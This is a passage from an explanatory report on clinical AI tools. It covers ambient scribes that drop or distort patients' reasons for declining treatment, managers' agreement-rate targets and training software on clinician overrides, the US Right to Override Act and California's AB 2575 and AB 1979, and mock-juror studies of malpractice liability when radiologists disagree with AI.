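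Clinicians in the emergency department study mostly added text. Across 248 notes they typed 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, a ratio of about eight to one. Some of the additions probably concerned things nobody had said aloud, such as test results that came in later. Still, the ratio suggests that clinicians spend more effort filling gaps than removing mistakes.

Gaps are also harder to find. *For the record*, a review of ambient tools in dentistry and medicine, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper adds that omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. Dr. Nolan would probably stop at "Start atorvastatin", which is plainly wrong. She could more easily read past a draft that said only "Statin discussed, patient declined".

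Clinicians can also edit out a reason that the software kept in the draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes from 73 Irvine clinicians. Edits most often concerned tests, procedures and other orders (40%), followed by symptoms (30%) and medications (27%). Clinicians also removed or rewrote patients' explanations, such as a woman's belief that her symptoms came from her thyroid, and often shortened or moved details of patients' home lives.

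They usually had sensible motives. In the interviews, clinicians said that a note shouldn't read like a transcript and that colleagues need to be able to read it quickly. But a doctor who followed that rule to keep the note tidy would cut "doesn't want to find out at the top of a ladder" because it looks like chat.

Editing can also make the wording worse. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 drafted sections and their final versions for 251 terms that may stigmatise patients. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Those totals mean little, because the list includes "control", which doctors routinely use about blood pressure, and "declined", which fairly describes what Mr. Reyes did. The counts for individual words are more informative. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times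 and removed it 12 times, and added "reluctant" 134 times and removed it 35 times. "Nonadherence" was also among the words they added most often. The word "non-compliant" in Mr. Reyes's chart may therefore have come from a clinician rather than the software.

### Suggested codes and orders

A code doesn't record the reason for a decision, and it can change what kind of decision the record describes. Some of the Irvine clinicians complained that drafts turned side issues into separate diagnoses. In Mr. Reyes's case, the remark about his thighs might become a suggested code for statin intolerance. Dr. Nolan could easily accept it, since it is half true and explains why he has no prescription. But the record would then describe a value-based departure as a medical one. After he retires, the next doctor to open his record would think he can't take statins and might never offer him one.

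Billing affects what goes into these records. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised trial of 66 Wisconsin practitioners in which diagnosis codes met billing rules more often with an ambient tool. A code can meet those rules without describing the patient's decision. But American doctors can sometimes bill for time spent discussing options, and one Irvine clinician pointed out that "talking about things that are not done is still time we spent". This gives doctors a reason to record a treatment that the patient declined, though a payer probably won't care why.

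Some of the clinicians wanted the tool to prepare any prescription they mentioned aloud. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, says that ambient tools are likely to start ordering medicines and tests. The Irvine clinicians corrected orders more often than anything else in their drafts. No published trial seems to have measured how often clinicians accept the codes or orders that ambient tools suggest.

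NHS England sent the letter jointly with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. According to the letter, tools meant only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review need not count as medical devices. Tools meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or to carry out clinical actions automatically, do count. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers previously had to register their products as devices to get onto the NHS's list. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also object that the decision relies on doctors to judge accuracy without training in how to do so.

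The distinction depends on a tool's intended purpose, so it is awkward to apply when a draft goes wrong. A summarising tool isn't meant to recommend treatment, but a mistaken "Start atorvastatin" in its draft could influence Dr. Nolan much as a treatment card would. Under the letter, managing that risk falls to users, who must review and approve whatever the tool produces, and to hospitals, which should train users and consider automation bias. The letter sets no minimum review time.

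### Drafts that keep the patient's reasons

The trials of ambient tools compare them with ordinary note-writing or with each other. They haven't isolated the design features that would help with value-based departures, so the evidence for each feature is indirect.

The most useful change would be a fixed section in the draft for treatment decisions, with separate lines for what the doctor offered, what the patient chose, and the patient's reason in their own words. If the transcript contained no reason, the tool would leave that line blank and highlight it, so Dr. Nolan would see a gap she might otherwise have missed. However, the software might invent a reason. Fox and colleagues found that when a name was inaudible or a patient's sex was unstated, the products sometimes made up the missing detail, and one note named a patient after a chemotherapy drug. The tool should therefore fill the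 reason line only with a quotation from the transcript.

Linking each sentence of the draft to the matching part of the transcript would help clinicians catch invented content. Dr. Nolan could click on "non-compliant" and find that nobody had said anything of the kind. Links don't help with an omission, because there is no sentence to click on. Automated checking has a similar weakness, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). One instruction it reproduces tells the checking model to look at each thing in the note that differs from the transcript, and a missing reason isn't in the note. To catch omissions, a tool could also list any transcript passages about a treatment choice that the draft hasn't used.

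In the earlier experiment on labelling clinical notes, flags showing the software's confidence made no measurable difference. They may also miss fluent mistakes that show no sign of uncertainty. Marking sentences by their consequences would probably be better. A tool could highlight every new prescription and every statement that a patient declined something, however confident the software was.

The tool should leave suggested codes and orders unselected, because defaults strongly affect prescribing and referrals. For Mr. Reyes, it could offer "declined after discussion" beside "statin intolerance" and let Dr. Nolan choose. She would then have to click to select every routine code too, so a hospital might leave only the codes and orders that concern a treatment decision unselected.

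Correcting drafts by voice would cut the typing. NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether users can edit by speaking during or after the visit, and some Irvine clinicians wanted to tell the tool how to rewrite a passage. Others already summarise the visit aloud before it ends. Dr. Nolan could say, "So you'd rather not take a statin while you're still on roofs, even though it would lower your risk from 12% to 9%, and we'll talk again in April." That takes about ten seconds and records everything the note needs.

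It also lets the patient object. If Dr. Hale had been required to tell Mr. Brandt, "You'd rather have monitoring than an operation that might cure you," Mr. Brandt might well have asked what operation he meant. Guo and colleagues warn that doctors who speak for the benefit of the software may fall into jargon and confuse patients. A summary addressed to the patient in plain words should avoid that. The summary would still fail as a check with a patient who agrees with everything the doctor says.

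### How much of the saved time to keep for review

All these features depend on the doctor having time to read the draft. Ambient tools save time, though less than early tests suggested. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated primary care visits, the share of the visit clinicians spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2%.

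Trials in working clinics found much smaller time savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months. Compared with the usual-care group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX Copilot. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both tools. In the Wisconsin trial, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

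Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, which appears to cite the same study, users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. A clinician with 40 hours of appointments a week would save 67 minutes a week, and an extra half-hour visit every two weeks would take up about 15 of those minutes. So these clinicians seem to have kept most of the time they saved.

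Their employers may not let that continue. NHS England wants ambient tools to make room for more appointments, starting in outpatient clinics, and hospitals that pay for the software will want something in return. That is reasonable, since extra appointments help patients on waiting lists. But if a manager fills all of the average time saved with visits, the doctors with the most unusual patients will run out of time first, as Dr. Pike did with his medication queue.

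*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that in more than 10,000 emergency visits, doctors using an AI scribe spent 72.6 seconds less on each note during their shifts, including editing time. That saves about 24 minutes over 20 patients. As a compromise, a hospital could use 16 of those minutes for other work and leave eight for more careful review, enough for about eight corrections as long as Mr. Reyes's.

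## Performance records, discipline and laws protecting overrides

Even a clinician with enough time to review a recommendation may hesitate to depart from it if her manager will see that she did. A few ordinary management decisions can turn the log of her answers into a way to judge her performance.

### How a log becomes a penalty

Dr. Nolan's medication queue records every recommendation, her response and her login. Her practice manager wants to know whether the software is worth its price, so he asks for a monthly report, and the easiest figure to produce is each doctor's agreement rate. When he notices that the rates differ, he sets a target of 90% and brings it up at annual appraisals. A doctor who misses it two years running loses her bonus. He didn't intend to punish disagreement, but the target does so without requiring him to find out why a doctor declined a recommendation.

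Suppose he pulls 400 recommendations each for Dr. Nolan and Dr. Pike, who are equally good doctors. When patients are willing to follow the software, each doctor rejects 5% of its recommendations because it has the facts wrong. But 5% of Dr. Nolan's patients decline after a proper discussion, compared with 25% of Dr. Pike's, because Dr. Pike looks after the two nursing homes and many of his patients are frail and tired of taking tablets.

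| | Dr. Nolan | Dr. Pike |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 400 | 400 |
| Declined by an informed patient or proxy | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected by the doctor on the facts | 19 | 15 |
| Accepted | 361 | 285 |
| Agreement rate | 90.25% | 71.25% |
| Agreement rate with informed refusals left out | 95% | 95% |

If a share d of patients decline the recommendation, and the doctor rejects a share f of the remaining recommendations, the agreement rate is (1 − d) × (1 − f). For Dr. Nolan that is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, just above the target. For Dr. Pike it is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%. Even if the software never made a mistake, he couldn't get above 75% without overruling his patients.

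To reach 90% he needs 360 acceptances, 75 more than he has. He could get 15 by accepting recommendations he believes are wrong. The other 60 would have to come from the 100 patients who said no.

Leaving informed refusals out of the calculation removes the difference. Dr. Nolan accepted 361 of the remaining 380 recommendations and Dr. Pike 285 of 300, which is 95% in each case. His patients' refusals no longer count against Dr. Pike, but the corrected figure is still a poor measure of quality, since a doctor who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 100%.

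The corrected rate would also overstate the performance of Dr. Hale, the lung specialist who decides for his older patients that they wouldn't want surgery. If he recorded 100 "informed refusals" from patients he had never properly informed, his corrected rate could be 95% too.

### Informed dissent in English general practice

England has allowed this kind of exclusion since 2004, when the National Health Service began paying family doctors partly through the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The framework rewards practices for the share of eligible patients who get recommended care or reach a target such as a certain blood pressure. A practice can leave a patient out of the calculation for approved reasons, including that the treatment would be unsafe for him or that he has heard what it involves and doesn't want it, which is known as *informed dissent*. The NHS called such exclusions exception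 reporting until 2019 and now calls them personalised care adjustments.

*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence of widespread gaming, in which practices exclude patients who would worsen their figures. Across 8,105 practices, the median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and the researchers estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost.

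*Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) examined the reasons for exclusions. Informed dissent made up about 30% of exclusions, but the median practice used it for only 0.44% of patients. Practices that had missed the maximum payment the year before used it more. Some of them may have been gaming the scheme, or they may have had patients like Dr. Pike's, who would make a practice both miss its targets and report more refusals. Neither study asked patients what they had been told, so the share of refusals that were truly informed is unknown.

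A hospital shouldn't take 0.44% as the normal refusal rate for its own tools, because many of the English targets concern routine checks and measurements, which few people mind. More people would object to lung surgery at age 78.

The scheme does show that a large health system can pay for performance and still let patients decline treatment without their doctor losing pay. Dr. Pike's practice could copy it by reporting two figures for each doctor, the corrected agreement rate and the share of patients recorded as declining. A high share of refusals would be a reason to review some of them but wouldn't count as a failure.

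A reviewer could check a doctor's recorded refusals quickly by picking ten at random and phoning the patients. The calls would be necessary because Dr. Hale's notes look fine. If 30% of a doctor's recorded refusals were uninformed, the chance that all ten would be genuine is about 3% (0.7^10). For a doctor who had misled half his patients, it would be about 0.1%.

### Training the software on overrides

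Developers could also use override data to train clinical AI, which wouldn't involve managers, at least at first. Singh, Gupta and colleagues, who work at Altitude, a company whose software supports the care of people with chronic diseases, proposed this in *Learning from Disagreement* (April 2026). Language-model developers already train their models on people's choices between two answers. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides are better training data because an expert has looked at the recommendation and preferred something else for a real patient, and the developer can later see how the patient did.

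They write about "value-based care", meaning contracts that pay for results, such as a patient's blood pressure coming under control, instead of for each visit. This is different from a clinician's value-based reasons for departing from a recommendation.

Singh and colleagues' main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the blood tests and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Ranking clinicians by agreement rate would put her at or near the top. Singh and colleagues say her acceptance is nearly worthless as evidence, and that the nurse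 practitioner's override is better evidence about his confidence than about the drug.

So they sort overrides into five types, each with its own consequence for the software.

| Type of override | What lies behind it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't | Give the software more information about patients |
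| Judgement | Both have the same information, and the clinician disagrees | Correct the recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools today | Leave it out of the training data |
| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | Teach the software the rule |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Update the clinician's score, and perhaps offer help |

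The *capability score* runs from 0 to 1. Each clinician has a separate one for each area of medicine, and it can change over time. It determines how much the software learns from her choices:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × capability score

β₀ is a small weight that every clinician gets, and β₁ sets how much skill adds to it. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, β₁ is 1, and 50 clinicians see the heart failure recommendation. Thirty-five have a skill score of 0.2 and override it, while 15 have a score of 0.9 and accept it. A simple count is 35 to 15 against the drug, and software trained on that count might stop recommending it. With the weights, each override counts for 0.3 and each acceptance for 1.0, so the total is 10.5 against and 15 in favour. The actual method fits a statistical model rather than counting votes, but the weights have this effect. They prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in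 which software drops good advice because many clinicians find it hard to follow.

The developer calculates the scores without testing the clinicians. It first trains a model of which treatments are best, then scores each clinician by how well the model predicts her choices. Clinicians whose choices the model can't predict get low scores. The developer then retrains the model, giving high scorers more weight, and repeats the scoring and retraining until the results settle.

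### Where a patient's wishes fit

A value-based departure fits best in the context category. Mrs. Doyle's specialist knew about the husband and the lifting, which the card didn't include. The right response would be to let the software account for such circumstances, which is close to what McDougall wanted from value-flexible AI. But none of the five types is about what a patient wants. Singh and colleagues mention "patient preference" only once, as a reason a clinician might pick from a list, and they treat those reasons as useful but noisy clues to the type.

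Without such a reason, the software has to guess the type from patterns that count against Dr. Pike. Repeatedly overriding in one area of medicine suggests a capability problem, and so does rejecting what most high-scoring colleagues accept. Dr. Pike does both because his patients differ from theirs. If his score fell from 0.9 to 0.2, his weight would fall from 1.0 to 0.3, and the software would learn no more from the refusals of his 100 patients than from 30 refusals reported by a top-scoring colleague. It would then learn less about frail patients and predict his choices less well, which would be further grounds for a low score.

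Singh and colleagues see a danger in training a model on clinicians and then using it to grade them, so they check the finished model against what happened to patients. That check is good at catching factual mistakes, but it can wrongly count a choice based on a patient's values as an error. The payment scheme they like best, a US government model called ACCESS, pays according to whether a patient reaches a threshold such as controlled blood pressure within the year. Mr. Doyle's blood pressure will stay high without the second tablet, so by that measure his outcome is poor and Dr. Nolan's override looks like an error, though she did what he had always wanted. Many patients accept higher blood pressure for a better quality of life, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that changes in quality of life often don't appear in insurance claims or medical records.

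The score could also be used to rate staff. The proposal already includes a dashboard that would show supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which areas, and whether the gaps are closing. Its stated purpose is training, and a new nurse practitioner might welcome the help, which could be as simple as a line confirming that the patient's kidney tests are good enough for the drug. But Singh and colleagues don't discuss how to keep the dashboard out of appraisals, and a manager choosing between two people for promotion will be tempted to look at it.

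Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would answer 400 to 600 recommendations a week. That adds up to 10,000 or more in six months. The typical radiologist in the blood-clot study saw about seven flagged scans a year, too few to judge her performance reliably. Chance would have much less effect on a score based on 10,000 answers, so a manager may feel sure of the score even if it measures the wrong thing.

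A developer could avoid most of this by treating value-based departures as a sixth type. If a clinician tapped "Doesn't fit this patient's goals", the software would add the goal to its information about the patient and leave the clinician's capability score unchanged. Singh and colleagues' proposal is still untested. They say it grew out of work on one platform and that they will report on its validation separately.

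### What reporters have found

Clinicians could be punished for overriding a tool, but actual cases are hard to find. The best-documented accounts of clinicians who couldn't simply override a tool come from two news stories, both about nurses and sepsis warnings.

In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal reported the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who got an alert that her patient might have sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood sample that the protocol called for.

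Matthew Perrone of the Associated Press reported the other case in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was supposed to give a flagged patient a large dose of fluid at once. He realised that the patient was on dialysis and that so much fluid could be dangerous. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A nearby doctor stepped in, and the patient got a slow infusion.

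These accounts rest largely on what the nurses said. Neither nurse was punished for an override. Beebe complied because she feared discipline, and Hart needed a doctor's backing. Both nurses thought the tool or protocol was medically wrong for the patient, so these were factual disagreements. There seems to be no published case of a clinician disciplined for following a patient's informed wishes against a tool's advice. Such discipline may be very rare, or clinicians who expect trouble may accept the recommendation, leaving nothing to report.

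Unions make broader claims. Bannon's article cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients. Of those, 31% said they weren't allowed to override it and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the figures cover decisions about staffing as well as care. When California's governor vetoed a bill on overrides in September 2026, the union said he had given hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses", in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. That is a prediction about what hospitals will do, and the statement doesn't name any nurse who has been disciplined.

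Employers already use software to score healthcare workers in other ways. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with a system that scores her empathy. The system isn't a clinical tool and she wasn't overriding a recommendation, but her problem resembles Dr. Pike's.

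### The Right to Override Act

In October 2025, U.S. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997). It would apply to almost anyone who employs or engages health professionals, including hospitals that merely grant a doctor admitting privileges. It would also cover the people who decide for insurers whether to pay for treatment, which would have included the doctors who signed off on Cigna's denials.

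Employers would need a policy letting professionals override a tool promptly whenever they judge this "appropriate for the patient". That wording is broad enough to cover value-based departures, since nobody would have to show that the tool was wrong. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and collect their feedback on tools that often need overriding.

The bill defines override data broadly, including metadata and audit logs. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. The rule on groups would matter in Dr. Pike's practice, for example. If the manager published only the two doctors' average of 80.75%, Dr. Nolan, who knows her own rate is 90.25%, could work out that Dr. Pike's is 71.25%.

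There are two exceptions. An employer may share the data when telling a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in the patient's care. It may also share the data in a civil, criminal or administrative case about malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. Mrs. Doyle's family could therefore still obtain the log if they sued. The bill also states that it does not protect clinicians from malpractice claims. Employers could still review how well the tools perform.

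Each employer would need a committee on its AI tools, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, and with union members where staff have a union. The committee would meet at least every three months, advise on policy, and report its findings. Such a committee might well have told Dr. Pike's manager what was wrong with the 90% target before the manager set it.

The bill would bar employers from punishing a professional for an override that met its conditions. Forbidden punishments would include dismissal, loss of pay, a worse schedule, a missed promotion and a poor performance review. Of these, the performance review is where an agreement rate would most likely be used against a clinician. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue, and a court could award up to three times their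 losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each punishment linked to an override. Retaliating against someone for complaining about a violation would cost more, between $10,000 and $100,000. The Department of Health and Human Services would separately enforce the rules on policies and data sharing, with civil penalties modelled on those for breaches of medical privacy.

The ban on sharing is both too narrow and too wide. The bill doesn't define sharing, so a manager who looked up the log himself might argue that nobody had shared anything with him. Read literally, the ban would also stop the hospital from showing Dr. Hale his own figures, because neither exception covers that. It might keep the specialist's line about Mr. Doyle from reaching the next doctor, since her reason for dismissing the card is data about a departure from the card's recommendation. The ban would also be hard to reconcile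 with the way Singh and colleagues propose to train software, which depends on linking each answer to a named clinician and sending the resulting scores to supervisors.

A narrower rule might work better. A hospital could share data that names a clinician with that clinician, the people treating the patient, and a small group of clinical reviewers, but keep it from anyone who decides pay, promotion or contracts. If the reviewers phoned some of Dr. Hale's patients and found that he hadn't told them about surgery, the hospital could discipline him for failing to inform them, which is misconduct whether or not software was involved.

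At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) listed three sponsors for the bill, all Democrats, and no action since it went to committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### California's AB 2575

California came much closer. In February 2026, Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575, which the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of an April version, quotes her argument that employers press healthcare workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers then risk the blame when the advice fails. National Nurses United also said the bill would let staff override unsafe AI without fear of retaliation. Neither statement includes an actual case.

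The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' organisation, opposed the bill, putting it on the other side from the state's nurses' union. In a July briefing, California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), hospitals argued that clinicians already have full authority over care, and that the bill would prevent a hospital from taking corrective action when a clinician wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and harms a patient. The wider coalition added in an August letter, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that even a review by the clinician's peers could expose the hospital to a claim.

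The best objection to laws protecting overrides is that hospitals can't protect patients from bad overrides if they can't look into them, and some kidney and drug-dose warnings are nearly always right. The April version was open to this objection because it barred employers from retaliating "based on" an override without saying what else they could consider.

Legislators then narrowed it. The final text, as printed in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), bars retaliation against a worker based "solely" on her overriding or relying on a tool. She would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice and follow her employer's written procedures. So a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for dismissing a sepsis alert without examining the patient, if the missing examination was the real reason. Legislators also removed the long disclosures about each tool, which the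 hospitals had also complained about.

One clause in the final text would have helped Dr. Pike by barring employers from relying on a procedure that required staff to accept a tool's output or refrain from overriding it. A 90% agreement target is not quite an order to accept any particular recommendation, but clinicians can meet it only by accepting most of them, and a low agreement rate only reflects how often they override the tool. Under that clause, punishing him for a low rate would probably have been illegal.

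The word "solely" would also have let employers evade the ban by citing another fault as well, such as late notes or a missed training course, and most people's records contain one. The federal bill bars punishing someone "because" she overrides, which looks harder to get around. But the California bill protected clinicians who had followed a tool, and the federal bill does not. Without that protection, a hospital could blame a nurse whether she followed the tool or overrode it.

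AB 2575 would also have barred developers and hospitals from escaping liability in lawsuits by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the tool broke the causal link between them and the harm.

LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 15 in May, but the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour on 28 August, three short of the 21 votes needed for a majority of its 40 members. The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill and passed an amended version three days later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

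His veto message focused on who would enforce the protection against retaliation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not mention the provision on lawsuits in the message, so his view of it is unknown.

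The legislators had anticipated this objection. Under the final text, the Commissioner would not have had to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, and her decisions would not have settled malpractice cases or licensing disputes. But she would have had to decide why the employer had acted. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert, and says the reason was her poor examination of the patient. The Commissioner could check whether the hospital had suspended other nurses for poor examinations when no alert was involved, or whether a manager's emails mentioned agreement rates, as labour officials routinely do in other disputes. If she found no such emails and no similar cases, the Commissioner would have to ask whether the examination really was bad, which is a clinical question. Newsom's objection therefore has some force, but only in some disputes. A later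 bill could meet it by having the Commissioner get an opinion from the relevant licensing board in those cases.

### What California did enact

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. From January 2027, assuming the law takes effect on California's usual date, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when decision support informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI perform, on its own, any clinical task that legally requires a licence. The full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Hospitals found this bill much easier to accept, and the California Hospital Association's bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026), lists the association's position as neutral after amendments.

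*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents AB 1979 under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". In practice, most clinicians could already make that call. The law doesn't ban retaliation, set limits on override data or give clinicians a new way to complain if an employer penalises them. Licensing boards are mainly responsible for enforcement. The Medical Board can act against a doctor who breaks the rule, and a board can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Setting a target for how often clinicians agree with the tool wouldn't usually count as unlicensed practice, and the law specifies no fine for a hospital that sets one.

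Much will depend on what "reasonable steps" means, which no court or board has yet had to decide. A button that lets a clinician decline a recommendation as quickly as she accepts one would surely help a hospital show that it had taken such steps. A 90% target would make this harder to show, because Dr. Pike can meet it only by giving up the judgement that the law is supposed to preserve.

The law also exempts software used for documentation that "does not involve the application of professional judgment". A reminder to book a blood test is plainly exempt, but an ambient tool is harder to classify because a draft like Mr. Reyes's can propose a treatment.

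Another law Newsom signed that day bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. It would stop software from sending Dr. Pike a warning letter on its own, but the practice manager could still read the 71% on his screen and write the letter himself.

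## Malpractice liability when clinician and AI disagree

Keeping the practice manager from seeing Dr. Pike's figures wouldn't protect the doctor if a patient was harmed and sued. The patient's lawyer could still obtain the log, and a court would have to decide whether declining the software's advice was negligent.

### What a court has to decide

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances), and that this caused her injury. A bad outcome doesn't show that he fell below that standard, nor does a decision that turned out to be wrong if a competent doctor could have made it at the time.

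Countries differ over who judges this. In the United States, it is usually a lay jury, which hears experts hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on an independent expert they appoint. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the English test to *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had given no muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about relaxants at the time, and the patient lost because a responsible body of them would also have given none. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, English courts can also reject a body of medical opinion that doesn't stand up to logic.

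*Bolam* still applies when a doctor has used AI, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's summary of an expert group's view.

Under this test a doctor can lose a malpractice case whether she follows the software or rejects it. Berz imagines a clinician who orders no further tests because a tool missed a brain tumour. If a respected body had endorsed the tool, relying on it would usually count as reasonable. It might not if the clinician ignored symptoms that suggested a tumour, or used the tool on a kind of patient it wasn't built for. A clinician who rejects a correct warning is also at risk, because the log shows that the tool warned her.

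### Mock jurors and a missed abnormality

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues measured how much rejecting a correct AI warning hurts a radiologist's legal defense. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the figures. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story, asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

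| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer, compared with no AI. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI.

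When jurors were told that half the AI's flags for the bleed were false alarms, they blamed the radiologist no more than if there had been no AI. For the cancer, telling them the error rates made a difference of under six points, which could be chance with about 135 people in each version. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and that error rates correct this.

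That may not be the whole explanation, because a 1% error rate makes the AI sound very good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 80 scans, 40 of them correctly. The other 10 bleeds are among the 920 scans it clears, so about 1% of its clearances are wrong. This AI has missed a fifth of all the bleeds, but a juror who hears only "1%" might conclude that anything it missed must have been almost invisible. The radiologist would then benefit from the juror's excessive faith in the software. A lawyer for the patient would want the jury to hear that the AI missed a fifth of the bleeds.

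### Reading the scan before the AI does

The same team's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether how the radiologist works affects blame. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, again describes a missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and worsens bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

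In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, while in the other she read it both before and after seeing the flag. Of the 142 mock jurors who read the first version, 106 (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read the second. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the earlier experiment used the same hypothetical case. In that experiment, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, so reading the scan before seeing the flag seems to remove most of the extra blame, although the comparison is rough because it involves two separate groups of people.

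The radiologist in the second version differed by looking twice and by forming an opinion before the software could influence it. The experiment can't show which of these impressed the jurors. If the second look did, a radiologist who reread a flagged scan carefully might get the same protection without an independent first read. Hospitals may still want the independent read for accuracy.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves each practice to weigh its legal risk against the time it takes to read every scan twice. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". That caution leads to extra tests and worry for patients.

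The participants read a short vignette alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. In every version where the AI raised a flag, it was right and the patient was harmed. The disagreement was also purely factual. Nobody in the vignette consulted the patient, and no patient would want a brain bleed missed.

### Rejecting advice about treatment

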